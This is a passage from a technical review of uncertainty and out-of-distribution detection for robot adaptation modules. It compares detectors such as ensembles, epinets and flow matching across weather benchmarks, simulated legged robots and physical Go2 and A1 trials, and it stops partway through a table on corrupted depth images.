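A detector is less necessary if the estimate can be kept reliable when the simulator doesn't match the data. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (Ward, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary networks gave misleading and erratic posteriors on such data. Its method assumes that each summary of the data may contain an error, infers the error-free summary, and gives that to the network. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) also concentrates the training simulations near the observed data. In two synthetic examples and one real one, the combination was more accurate and better calibrated than standard methods.

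For the 9 kg crate, such a correction would move the reading back to about 3 or 4 kg, and the estimate would be just under 3 kg. This prevents wild extrapolation but leaves the estimate 6 kg too low. The size of the correction is more useful than the corrected estimate, because a shift of 5 or 6 kg clearly indicates misfit. The method of Kelly and colleagues also needs separate training for each observed dataset, so a robot could not run it ten times a second.

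*Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) reports a test in which the simulator was right and only the range of parameters was unusual. The data were spectra from a stream of stars with few heavy elements, while the training simulations represented the galaxy's general population of stars. The paper's method performed well. Unlike the 9 kg crate, however, such stars probably did appear in training, though rarely.

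*Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) suggests that the summary network generalises better than the part that turns summaries into a posterior. On real radio measurements that did not fit the simulator, the paper kept the learned summaries but replaced the network's posterior with one from further simulations, which were selected by comparing their summaries with the observed one. Predictions improved markedly. If adaptation modules behave the same way, a hidden layer may still hold useful information when the final estimate is wrong.

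### Comparisons between detectors

The best-known early comparison is by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They tested classifiers on images, text and advertising data that they made progressively less like the training data. One measure was calibration, which means that predictions made with 80% probability should be right 80% of the time. Every method became less well calibrated as the shift increased. A method that adjusts confidence after training did well on familiar data but fell behind under shift, so good calibration on familiar data did not guarantee good calibration on other data. Ensembles were best on most measures, and combining just five models gave much of the benefit.

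*The Neural Testbed* (2021), by the team behind the epinet, used test problems generated from random neural networks, so the correct probabilities were known. Some popular methods predicted single labels accurately but did badly at predicting several labels jointly. As in the ImageNet test of epinets, the test inputs came from the training distribution, so the results do not show how variance behaves on an unfamiliar history.

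*Shifts* (Malinin, Band and colleagues, 2021) tests regression under natural shift. Ten models predicted air temperature from 123 weather measurements and forecasts. Their training data came from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and April. One shifted test set came from snowy climates in July and August. The other, further from the training data, came from snowy and polar climates between May and July. The models were boosted decision trees, which extrapolate differently from ReLU networks because their output stays constant outside the training range.

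Each model predicted a mean and a variance, so the two terms of total variance can be compared. The AUC (also written AUROC) measures how well the score separates shifted inputs from familiar ones. The last column shows how well the score separates acceptable predictions from bad ones on the second test, which mixed familiar and shifted data.

| Score | AUC, first test | AUC, second test | Finding bad predictions, second test |
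|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.63 | 0.66 | 52.4% |
| Disagreement between means | 0.82 | 0.78 | 49.8% |

Disagreement was much better than total variance for detecting shifted weather, but slightly worse for detecting bad predictions. Some familiar weather is hard to predict, and only total variance includes predicted noise.

Across the two shifted sets, AUC did not rise with the size of the errors. The ensemble's typical error was 1.5°C on familiar data, 2.1°C on the first shifted set and 2.4°C on the second. But the AUC for separating shifted from familiar data by ensemble disagreement was lower for the second set than for the first.

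Malinin and colleagues also measured how quickly error falls as a person replaces predictions with the true temperatures, starting with the most uncertain. The area under this curve was 2.32 for a single model and 1.34 for the ensemble, where lower is better. Replacing predictions in random order would give half the mean squared error, or about 2.33 for a single model and 2.0 for the ensemble. A single model's predicted variance was therefore close to useless for finding its largest errors, but many of the ensemble's largest errors could be found from its total variance.

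### Whether ensembles add more than accuracy

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that much of the benefit attributed to ensembles comes from their accuracy. In their experiments on image classifiers, a single larger network could match an ensemble's uncertainty estimates and robustness to distribution shift. Performance on shifted data closely tracked performance on familiar data, and diversity between ensemble members did not meaningfully improve uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar images.

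In the weather results, by contrast, better accuracy alone would not explain how much the ensemble reduced the area under the replacement curve. That area fell by 42%, while mean squared error fell by only about 14%, from 4.7 to 4.0. However, Malinin and colleagues did not compare the ensemble with one larger model, which might also have predicted variance better.

The two results may be compatible, because a classifier always outputs probabilities, and a larger classifier can output better ones. A standard adaptation module outputs only an estimate, so making it larger does not give it a variance. An engineer who follows Abe and colleagues would have to add a variance head, which would not be trained on unfamiliar histories.

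### What a high AUC shows

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the more basic criticism that uncertainty about the label does not measure whether a picture is unfamiliar. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate the two. If a picture of an aeroplane happens to contain such features, the network may confidently call it a cat, even though it is uncertain about an ambiguous pet. The paper makes a similar objection to using distance between features, and argues that larger models, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty do not remove the mismatch between what these methods measure and whether an input is unfamiliar.

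The criticism also applies to an adaptation module. If the module is trained on payloads from −1 to 3 kg, its uncertainty about the payload is high for a familiar history that fits both 1 and 3 kg, and may be low for the 9 kg crate. The criticism applies less to a detector that models the histories themselves, such as a network that predicts the next state, because that detector measures how familiar the history is.

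Recognising novelty may be the wrong goal. Malinin and colleagues argue that a score should be judged by how well it tracks error, because a model may be accurate on some shifted data and inaccurate on rare familiar data. This standard suits a robot whose fallback has drawbacks, since there is no reason to use the fallback for a novel load that the policy can handle. Even by this standard, disagreement was the weaker of the two scores at finding inaccurate weather predictions. The standard also requires test data with known errors from the kinds of shift that matter, and nobody has such data for unforeseen conditions.

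AUC also does not depend on how rare novel histories are, although the share of flags that are correct does. Suppose that one history in a thousand is novel, and a detector flags 90% of novel histories and 1% of familiar ones. In a million histories it would flag 900 novel ones and 9,990 familiar ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct.

### Inputs chosen to defeat the detector

Nobody chose the shifts in these benchmarks with the detector in mind. Someone who wants a module to be wrong at low variance can find such inputs more easily by searching for exactly that combination. These inputs should exist because an ensemble, like a single module, has far fewer outputs than inputs. With GRAM's 672 inputs and the 40 outputs of five modules, a history can change slightly in at least 632 independent directions without changing, to a first approximation, either the estimate or the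 disagreement. If the true payload differs along one of these directions, the ensemble cannot detect the difference.

This count does not prove that an attacker can produce such a history. An attacker who can alter the sensor readings has wide freedom, but one who can only choose the crate or the floor can change the history only through physics, which may allow few of the 632 directions.

Schmitt and colleagues regard deliberate attacks as a subtle form of misspecification, and mention a proposed defence that makes the posterior less sensitive to its input. Making an adaptation module less sensitive makes it harder to mislead with small changes, but can also make large errors harder to detect. Yu and colleagues showed this for steering commands when the response was too weak.

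### What image benchmarks leave out

In many image benchmarks, the unfamiliar pictures have no correct answer. A photograph of a shirt is not any digit, so an experimenter can check whether a digit classifier is uncertain about it but not how wrong its answer is. Experimenters therefore cannot use these benchmarks to distinguish a harmless error, such as one about a heavy cart that the policy pulls anyway, from one that makes the robot fall. When a robot handles an unfamiliar 9 kg crate, the crate has a correct mass, so an experimenter can measure the error in the module's estimate.

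The unfamiliar pictures are also often very different from the training data. Clothing does not look like digits, whereas the 9 kg crate makes the legs sag only 12% more than they ever did in training. A detector's AUC on clothing is therefore a poor predictor of its AUC on a change of that size.

The largest difference is that a robot's policy acts on the module's estimate and the resulting movement becomes part of the next history, whereas a classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture. If the module underestimates the load, the legs may sag further with each step, which makes the histories stranger and easier to flag, though perhaps only shortly before a fall. Alternatively, the policy may compensate well enough that the histories still look ordinary. A fixed set of pictures, epidemic curves or weather records cannot show which of these happens.

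## Experiments with simulated robots and learned dynamics

In tests on simulated robots, the adaptation module's estimate affects how the robot moves, which in turn affects later estimates. The experimenter also knows the true payload at every step, and so could count how often a detector flags the 9 kg crate. Queeney and colleagues don't report this count for GRAM. They measured how well the robot walked, so readers have to infer the detector's contribution by comparing policies with and without it.

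### GRAM outside its training range

Queeney and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree Go2 on flat, solid ground. They varied friction from 0.05 to 4.5 times its normal value, the mass added to the trunk from −1 to 3 kg, and the strength of each of the twelve motors from 80% to 120%. Each joint also had a constant angle error of up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in either direction.

In each test, the robot had 20 seconds to follow a commanded velocity of up to 1 m/s along each horizontal axis. The score is the average reward for following the command, rescaled from 0 to 1. The "near" tests added 6 kg, a 5° slope, 5 cm of ground roughness or a frozen back hip joint. The "far" tests used 9 kg, a 10° slope, 10 cm of roughness or a frozen joint chosen at random. Only the added mass extends one of the training ranges, and the list of training contexts does not include the other changes.

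| Policy | Familiar conditions | Near tests | Far tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adaptive policy | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Robust training | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GRAM without the uncertainty gate | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| GRAM with separate training data | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Two policies with a switch | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

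The ordinary adaptive policy follows RMA, with a teacher and an adaptation module. Domain randomisation trains one policy across the same contexts without a teacher. In robust training, an adversary pushes the robot while it learns.

The ordinary adaptive policy did best in familiar conditions but lost more than half of its score in the far tests. The robustly trained policy lost only about a third, but its cautious gait somewhat reduced its performance in familiar conditions. GRAM came within 0.02 of the better of these two policies in both familiar conditions and the far tests, and beat both in the near tests.

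### How much the detector contributes

GRAM differs from the ordinary adaptive policy in two ways. Its policy also trains against pushes, and its gate replaces the estimate with a robust latent when the epinet's variance is high. The version without the gate keeps the push training but always uses the estimate. In the far tests it scored 0.55, which is 0.13 above the ordinary policy. GRAM scored 0.16 above the ordinary policy, so about four fifths of its gain was present without the gate.

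The remaining 0.03 is not firmly established, since the reported spreads of the two scores are 0.01 and 0.02. In the near tests, the version without the gate scored 0.80 and GRAM scored 0.79, so the gate had no measurable benefit. If all these differences are real, the gate lowers the score by 0.01 in familiar and near conditions and raises it by 0.03 in far ones. It would then improve a robot's average score only if the robot spent more than a quarter of its time in far conditions. Average return may understate the gate's value, though, because preventing one fall can matter more than many seconds of slightly better walking.

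Push training helps even a policy that never receives the robust latent in the tests, probably because a single network handles both kinds of latent. The encoder's latents start near zero, where the robust latent is, and move away only as far as adaptation requires. What the network learns about recovering from a push at zero probably carries over to nearby latents.

The way GRAM mixes ordinary and adversarial training affected its far score more than the gate did. GRAM alternates each simulated robot between the two kinds of training, so one walk can contain both. When Queeney and colleagues collected the two kinds of data separately, the far score fell from 0.58 to 0.46, four times the drop from removing the gate.

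The variant in the last row of the table comes closest to testing the detector alone. It uses an adaptive policy when the uncertainty is below a threshold and a robust policy when it is above. If the uncertainty had stayed above the threshold throughout the far tests, the robot would have used the robust policy and probably scored about 0.59. It scored 0.41, no better than the ordinary adaptive policy.

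This result is a bad sign for the switch, but it has more than one possible explanation. The uncertainty may have been too low to trigger the switch at many steps. The switch may have come too late, when the robot was already losing its balance, or the changes of gait may themselves have caused stumbles. A log of when the switch happened and when the robot fell would distinguish these cases.

### What the gate did during the tests

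Queeney and colleagues also plot the average of α, the share of the estimate that the gate lets through, and the average of its lowest quarter of values (the 25% conditional value at risk). In out-of-distribution conditions, the average of the lowest quarter was low but the overall average stayed moderate, so the gate closed at some moments and stayed largely open at others.

The GRAM paper interprets the moderate average α to mean that the robot needs the robust latent only at certain moments and can use its ordinary skills the rest of the time. GRAM's good scores in the near tests fit this interpretation. But a detector that misses many unfamiliar inputs could also produce a moderate average. For example, α would average 0.5 if the gate closed completely on half of the steps and wrongly stayed fully open on the other half. Rerunning the far tests with α fixed at 0, which keeps the gate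 closed, could help distinguish these explanations. If the robot then walked better, some of the open moments must have been harmful.

Queeney and colleagues don't report a detection rate, which would have been easy to compute as the share of steps in each OOD test whose variance exceeds GRAM's threshold δ. They also don't compare the epinet with an ensemble, dropout or any other detector. Their results therefore can't show whether an epinet is a good choice for detecting OOD inputs.

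GRAM's results on payload are more encouraging than those of the linear epinet in the earlier example, which gave a centred 9 kg crate the same variance as a 2 kg crate. GRAM's α fell for large added masses, so its epinet does respond to them, though it may be responding either to the load itself or to the stumbles that the load causes. A detector that responds only to stumbles leaves the robot much less time to react.

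### Widening the training range

The most direct way to fix the failure at 9 kg is to include that load in training. Queeney and colleagues repeated the training with added masses of −1 to 9 kg and tested every policy again with a 9 kg load. The ordinary adaptive policy now did best, GRAM performed about as well, and the robustly trained policy was too conservative.

GRAM's α also stayed high across the whole range of masses after the wider training. The same 9 kg load thus produced high variance in the original module and low variance in the more widely trained one, as a measure of training coverage should. The difference may partly reflect the robot's behavior, because the second policy had also learned to carry 9 kg. The robot presumably stumbled less, so the module received more ordinary histories.

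Widening the training range makes some histories harder to interpret. In the earlier example, the legs sagged equally under 6.75 kg with normal motors and 3 kg with weak ones, and a module trained only up to 3 kg estimated 3 kg. After training up to 9 kg, the ideal module would output an estimate between the two. That would be less accurate for the lighter load, but the training data would now include the ambiguity, so a variance head could learn to output a higher variance for such histories.

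The remedy works only for conditions that the engineer thinks of and the simulator can produce. Heavier crates are easy to add, but a frozen joint takes more work because it needs a new entry in the list of contexts. The robot may still develop a fault that nobody listed.

If a simulator can't supply the missing contexts, a network can generate artificial ones. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) starts from a design like PEARL's, which gives each task a latent. It mixes the latents of several training tasks, and a decoder network generates rewards and next states for the mixture. The policy then trains on both real and generated transitions.

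In two of the simulated tests, the mass of a walking or hopping body was multiplied by less than 0.5 or by 3 to 3.5 during training, and by 0.75 to 2.75 during testing. In the walking test, the method performed almost as well as a version also trained on the test masses. However, all the test masses lay between the two training ranges, so a mixture of training tasks could plausibly represent them, whereas the 9 kg crate lies beyond the end of its training range.

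Kim and colleagues allow mixtures that extend beyond the training latents, but the decoder that generates those transitions learned only from the training tasks. Their extrapolation tests changed the direction of movement or the position of a goal, but not the physics. Even between the two mass ranges, they got their best results by blending 10% of the generated next state with 90% of the recorded one. Using generated states in full made the agent overestimate its future rewards. For payloads, an engineer with a simulator is better off simulating the heavier crates than generating transitions for them with the decoder.

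### A correct estimate and a policy that still fails

The argument so far assumes that the wrong estimate causes the robot's failure. *LOAD* (Ren, Zhu and Xiong, 2026) tested this by giving some policies the true values. In its simulations, a Go2 robot walks along a narrow beam with one-kilogram sandbags in a basket on its back. A beam 8 cm wide leaves almost no room for a corrective step, so a small error is enough to make the robot fall.

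Ren and colleagues' system processes the history with two recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. One network is trained on the simulator's true values to estimate ten numbers that describe how the load changes the trunk's mass, centre of mass and resistance to rotation. The other is trained by reinforcement learning and outputs six numbers with no fixed physical meaning. The researchers trained six versions of the policy, which received no physical values, estimated ones or true ones, each with or without the six learned numbers. All six versions trained with 0 to 8 kg of sandbags.

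The table gives success rates on the 8 cm beam with 8 kg on the robot's left side, for the versions without the six learned numbers.

| Physical values given to the policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| Estimated | 62.0% |
| True | 78.6% |

Replacing the estimates with true values cut the failure rate from 38.0% to 21.4%, a relative reduction of 44%. The policy still failed in more than a fifth of its attempts, even with the true values for a load within the training range.

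At 10 to 12 kg, the policy with true values performed even worse. It received the correct mass but had never been trained with such a mass, so the policy network also had to extrapolate. Ren and colleagues conclude that correct physical values alone do not ensure success outside the training range.

This limits what an alarm can achieve. If a detector flags the 9 kg crate and someone weighs it and enters the correct figure, the robot might still fall, because its policy has learned no gait for that load. The alarm has to change the robot's behaviour, for example by switching to a gait trained against disturbances, slowing the robot down or stopping it. GRAM's gate is at least the right kind of response, since it changes how the robot walks instead of correcting the estimate.

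Estimates of mass, height of the centre of mass and resistance to rotation were also less accurate with 9 to 12 kg of sandbags than with 0 to 8 kg, while estimates of the centre of mass's horizontal position stayed accurate. This is probably because the basket limits how far sideways the bags can sit, so a heavier load takes the mass outside its training range but leaves the horizontal position mostly within its own. A single "OOD" label for the whole context would not show this difference.

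The six learned numbers helped considerably. A policy with both the estimates and the learned numbers succeeded in 95.3% of attempts with 8 kg on the 8 cm beam, but in 69.8% with 10 kg, which is 2 kg past the end of the range. Its success rate averaged 96.5% over all 49 combinations of beam width and payload, compared with 97.8% when the true values replaced the estimates. These averages are high mainly because most of the combinations are easy.

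Policies may also rank differently outside the training range than inside it. Ren and colleagues trained further versions that receive images of the beam from a simulated depth camera. With 8 kg on a 10 cm beam, the combined version succeeded in about 90% of attempts, and the version with only the estimated physical values succeeded in 12%. With 12 kg, the combined version stayed below 50% at every width, and the other version did better than it on the wider beams. Neither version measures its own uncertainty, and Ren and colleagues leave that for future work.

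### Disagreement that falls while the error grows

Two studies of learned dynamics models show how variance and error change together over time, which GRAM's scores do not. An adaptation module estimates a hidden condition from past movement, while a dynamics model predicts the next state. An agent can repeatedly feed that prediction back into the model to produce an imagined future, called a rollout, with no correction from real sensors.

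Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, asked whether disagreement between networks reveals when a rollout has gone wrong. They studied the recurrent state-space model, which Dreamer agents use to compress camera images into a latent state and predict how that state changes. They trained it five times on each of four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. They also separately trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state, and used the disagreement between them as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

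For each training run, the researchers labeled the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement in-distribution and the ten with the highest out-of-distribution (OOD). They used the model to predict 50 steps from each state, and a decoder turned each latent state into a position of the simulated body. They then ran the same actions in the simulator to get the true positions, and measured error as the average distance between the predicted and true positions.

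The error grew along the rollouts from both familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) starting states. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states. In the rollouts from OOD states, it started high but quickly fell to the same low level, while the error kept growing.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, a region of the latent space towards which the learned transitions pull the rollout. The region contains states that were common in training, so the five networks agree there. A hypothetical example shows how the two trends can occur together. The latent state encodes the weight of a 9 kg crate, and at every imagined step the model moves the encoded weight 30% of the way towards a familiar 3 kg. The true weight stays at 9 kg. The disagreement between the networks is 0.01 times the squared difference between the encoded weight and 3 kg.

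| Imagined step | Payload in the rollout (kg) | Error (kg) | Disagreement (kg²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 0.0003 |

At every step, the disagreement between the networks correctly reflects their uncertainty about a 3 kg crate, which is low because they can predict what happens to one, but the robot isn't carrying a 3 kg crate.

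A planner could partly guard against this by keeping the highest disagreement so far in a rollout instead of using only the latest value. In the example, the alarm from step 0 would persist. This would not help with rollouts from familiar states, where Berger and colleagues found that error grew without any period of high disagreement.

The model also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions. Berger and colleagues suggest that the attractor region contains mostly successful behaviour, because a trained agent behaves successfully much of the time. An agent that learns from such rollouts could come to prefer actions that succeed only in its model.

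The researchers compared this with an ensemble that predicts joint angles and velocities directly, without a latent state compressed from images. From an unfamiliar start, its rollout became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, so a detector would have flagged it. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the difference, because it used a similar running figure in a different simulated environment and the two models differ in more than their inputs.

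The evidence for the attractor itself is also limited. It comes from two-dimensional plots of latent states from the best training run on each task, and Berger and colleagues call what they saw there observations rather than definitive findings. They suspect that the cause is how these models learn their latent states, and that a better uncertainty estimate alone would not fix it.

The OOD starting states were chosen because the ensemble disagreed most on them, so the test left out unfamiliar states on which the networks agreed from the beginning. Some of the fall in disagreement is also expected, since states with the highest disagreement will usually lead to states with less, but neither point explains why the error kept growing.

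An adaptation module is less exposed to this failure because it receives real sensor readings at every step. Berger and colleagues included a similar condition, in which the model received a new image before each prediction, and the error from OOD starts decreased over time. But that condition involved unusual positions of a familiar body, so it doesn't show what would happen with an unfamiliar load. The attractor matters more for an engineer who uses a learned dynamics model as a misfit check. The check avoids the problem if it predicts one step ahead from real readings, but it may not if it predicts several seconds ahead.

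### Choosing actions by their uncertainty

Yu and colleagues compared detectors directly on a simulated vehicle whose model responds too weakly to steering near an obstacle. They let a controller propose random steering commands and used each detector as a filter. The filter rejected any command that scored above a threshold set to pass 90% of familiar inputs, and replaced it with the lowest-scoring command from a set of sampled alternatives. A run succeeded if the vehicle stayed clear of the obstacle.

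The experiments compared three scores: the nearest-neighbour distance described earlier, the disagreement among ten networks, and a score from flow matching. Flow matching trains a network to move predictions for familiar inputs towards a bell curve, and a prediction that ends up far from the centre gets a high score. Each row of the table gives results from 200 runs per model. The remedy is the training penalty that makes the dynamics model respond more strongly to steering.

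| Detector | Success, standard model | Success, with remedy | Commands rejected, standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.38 | 0.44 | 46% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.60 | 0.80 | 34% |
| Flow matching | 0.91 | 0.96 | 31% |

The ensemble rejected the most commands and kept the vehicle safe least often, so an overly permissive threshold alone does not explain its failures. A filter that replaces commands depends on how the alternatives are ranked, because it searches for the command with the lowest disagreement. If the ten networks agree on a wrong prediction for a dangerous command, the search will tend to find that command. A detector that only raises an alarm does not run such a search, so it does not steer the vehicle toward these errors.

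Yu and colleagues' ensemble probably performed poorly partly because its ten networks learned to imitate one dynamics model's predictions rather than the states that actually followed. If that model barely responds to steering, networks that imitate it well will barely respond either. An ensemble of adaptation modules trained on the simulator's true latents would not copy one model's mistakes, although its members could still share errors for the reasons given earlier. Flow matching has an advantage here because its network receives the steering command as a direct input, so its score can change even where the predicted state hardly does.

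With 200 runs per figure, the ensemble's improvement from 0.38 to 0.44 is little more than one standard error of the difference and could be chance. The improvement for nearest neighbours is more than four standard errors. The remedy therefore clearly helped the nearest-neighbour detector, which relies on the distances between predictions that the weak response had compressed.

Yu and colleagues normally apply the penalty to the 30% of training examples with the closest neighbours. When they applied it to all training examples, the success rate fell from 0.80 to 0.70 with the nearest-neighbour filter and from 0.96 to 0.93 with the flow-matching filter. The penalty also lengthened training from 23.1 to 27.6 hours.

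In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Here the filter used only ensemble disagreement, but it looked further ahead by learning from imagined rollouts to avoid states from which every available action would exceed the threshold. With the same imperfect policy in each case, the arm failed in 24.3% of 1,000 trials without a filter, 19.6% with a filter built on the standard dynamics model, and 15.0% with a filter built on the model trained with the remedy.

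Yu and colleagues then trained both a new policy and a filter inside each dynamics model. A trial could now end in failure or stay safe but unfinished.

| Dynamics model | Familiar inputs passed | Failed | Unfinished | Total unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 11.8% | 1.3% | 13.1% |
| With remedy | 80% | 4.6% | 15.7% | 20.3% |
| With remedy | 90% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 10.0% |
| With remedy | 95% | 8.5% | 0.7% | 9.2% |

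At the same 90% setting, the remedy cut failures by 60%, but the share of unsuccessful trials fell only from 13.1% to 10.0%, because the arm left more tasks unfinished. Tightening the filter to pass only 80% of familiar inputs prevented almost no additional failures and left three times as many tasks unfinished. The strength of the required response to actions also needs tuning. When Yu and colleagues raised its target from 8 to 12, the failure rate rose to 12.8%, slightly above the standard model's.

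The ensemble was useful in this task even though it had been the weakest detector in obstacle avoidance. Yu and colleagues point to the different roles of the two filters: in obstacle avoidance, disagreement had to rank individual commands correctly at every step, while the block filter uses values learned over many imagined trajectories, so errors at single steps may matter less. These trajectories were 15 steps long, compared with 50 in Berger and colleagues' experiments, which may have left less time for disagreement to fade. Yu and colleagues did not try the other two detectors on the blocks, so one of them might have prevented more failures.

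## Trials on physical robots

Physical robots often cope with conditions that were absent from their training. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues tested a policy outdoors on the A1 robot. Its simulated training had included uneven ground, but no stairs, vegetation or ground that sinks underfoot. The robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing. It walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials and crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80%. All these surfaces were outside the training distribution, so a perfect novelty detector would have flagged all of them, including the sand and mud, where the robot didn't need a warning.

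After training with loads of at most 6 kg, the same robot carried up to 12 kg over 3 m with a high success rate. Without the adaptation module, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kg, but it did not move forward. The module's estimate was therefore useful well outside its training range, and a detector that discarded it might have left the robot standing still.

By contrast, Queeney and colleagues' ordinary adaptive policy failed all five of its trials on a Go2 with a 9 kg load. The two tests were about equally far outside the training range. The A1 weighs about 12 kg and the Go2 about 15 kg, according to Wang and colleagues, so each robot weighed about 24 kg with its load, compared with at most 18 kg in training. But the A1's training rewarded forward speed only up to 0.35 m/s, while the Go2 was commanded to walk at 1 m/s. The A1 was also trained on uneven ground, and the Go2 only on flat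 ground. Walking slowly and training on uneven ground probably help a robot tolerate larger estimation errors, so distance from the training range is a poor predictor of failure on its own.

### GRAM's 105 trials

Queeney and colleagues tested three policies on the physical Go2: the ordinary adaptive policy, the robustly trained one and GRAM. Each policy had to walk 6 m, five times in each of seven scenarios. Four were moderate: an ordinary floor, a frozen back hip joint, and slopes of 5° up and down. In these four, every policy reached the goal every time. GRAM was the fastest, taking 8.2 seconds on average, compared with 8.7 for the robust policy and 9.4 for the ordinary adaptive policy.

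The ordinary adaptive policy was the best of the three in familiar simulated conditions, but on the physical robot it was the slowest even on the ordinary floor. Queeney and colleagues attribute this to differences between the simulator and the hardware. Wang and colleagues found one such difference on the same model of robot. Fast manoeuvres transferred badly to the hardware when the simulated motors had the manufacturer's torque limit of 45 Nm, and lowering the limit to 30 Nm helped substantially. A physical robot can therefore be slightly OOD even without an added load.

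The three hard scenarios separated the policies much more clearly.

| Policy | 9 kg payload | Slippery whiteboard | Ramp to foam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adaptive policy | 0/5 | 2/5 | 0/5 | 2/15 |
| Robust training | 5/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 12/15 |
| GRAM | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 15/15 |

The robust policy failed because its wide gait got the robot stuck. It carried the 9 kg load in all five trials without estimating the context, so GRAM's five successes with that load are weak evidence that its module detected anything.

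### Histories from two surfaces

The ordinary policy often failed just as the surface changed. The module's 16-step history takes 0.32 seconds to refill, and until then it mixes steps from both surfaces. The robot's back feet also reach the foam later than its front feet. If the front and back feet are 40 cm apart and the robot moves at 1 m/s, about 0.7 seconds pass between the first footfall on the foam and the first history recorded entirely on foam.

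The effect is easier to calculate for a payload. Suppose someone puts a 3 kg crate on an unloaded robot while it walks, and both 0 kg and 3 kg are within the training range. Suppose also that each time step gives one independent reading of the load with a standard error of 2 kg. Averaging 16 readings of a constant load then gives the standard error of 0.5 kg assumed in the earlier payload example. A module trained only on constant loads weights all 16 readings equally, because later readings of a constant load are no more informative than earlier ones.

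| Time since the crate landed (s) | Steps before and after | Average reading (kg) | Error (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 12 and 4 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.16 | 8 and 8 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.24 | 4 and 12 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.32 | 0 and 16 | 3.00 | 0 |

Halfway through, the average matches neither load. The belief's standard deviation is still 0.5 kg, because disagreement between the readings does not increase it. The same is true of PEARL's product of Gaussians.

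Even a misfit check would often miss this. The misfit total, computed as for PEARL, averages about 15 for a constant load, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. For the half-and-half history it is about 24, which is high but not unusual enough for a reliable alarm. Comparing the average of the first eight readings with that of the last eight works better, because the two differ by 3 kg with a standard error of 1 kg.

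A module can learn to rely on the later steps of its history if conditions change during training. In the simulations of Kumar and colleagues, conditions had a 0.4% chance of changing at each time step, so about 18% of the 50-step histories contained at least one change. The training target was always the latent for the current conditions. Training on these changes may have helped the A1 cross an oily plastic sheet with plastic on its feet, which it did in 90% of runs. In one plotted run, two entries of the latent changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed while the floor remained slippery. But such training covers only changes between familiar conditions, and a step from a familiar floor onto unfamiliar foam would still produce an unfamiliar history.

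A mixed history could help a detector because it is unfamiliar to a module trained on constant conditions. GRAM's variance may therefore have risen just when the robot stepped onto the foam. Queeney and colleagues plotted the gate's α for a simulated robot that received a 9 kg load ten seconds into a walk, but they report no α values from the physical robot.

### What fifteen trials can show

GRAM's perfect record does not establish a success rate near 100%. A policy with a true success rate of p succeeds 15 times in a row with probability p¹⁵. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest rate that the result leaves plausible:

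$$p^{15} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.82$$

GRAM might therefore fail in almost one trial in five. In each hard scenario it succeeded in all five trials, which rules out only success rates below about 55%. Showing a success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would take 299 trials without a failure.

The difference between 15 successes and 12 could also be chance. If GRAM and the robust policy were equally good and their three failures fell at random among the 30 trials, the robust policy would have all three about 11% of the time. Keeping the three scenarios separate hardly changes this figure. The same calculation for GRAM and the ordinary adaptive policy gives a probability of less than one in a million, so that difference is very unlikely to be chance. Both calculations treat the trials as independent, which is a generous assumption, because if one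 trained network crosses the same whiteboard five times, all five trials share any peculiarities of that network and whiteboard.

More trials of the same kind would not show whether GRAM's variance rose when its estimate was wrong. The robot may have crossed the foam because the variance rose and the gate closed, or because training against pushes had made it hard to topple regardless of the latent it received. In simulation, GRAM kept about four fifths of its advantage over the ordinary policy without the gate. Queeney and colleagues report no hardware trials of GRAM with the gate switched off, so the detector's contribution on the physical robot is unknown.

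An engineer could test the detector directly with the payload by weighing the crate and having the robot record its estimate and variance at every step. Since GRAM's estimate is a latent, the engineer would also have to train a model to convert it to kilograms. Foam is harder to test this way because the module's list of hidden conditions doesn't include it.

If a robot fell in everyday use, an investigator would need the same kind of log to trace the fall to a confident wrong estimate. The fall alone would not be enough evidence, because robots in the beam-walking simulations fell even when their policies had the true physical values.

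### Corrupted depth images

PROOF estimates terrain shape from depth images rather than estimating a payload from movement, but its tests do compare versions with and without a detector. In simulation, Wang and colleagues blocked the camera's view, added large patches and injected noise, all more strongly than in training. They ran 100 episodes per terrain and left out gaps and high platforms, which a robot cannot cross without vision. The table gives the percentage of successful crossings.

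| Version | Rough ground | Uphill | Downhill | Upstairs | Downstairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No variance head or gate | 96 | 79 | 84 | 73 | 91 |
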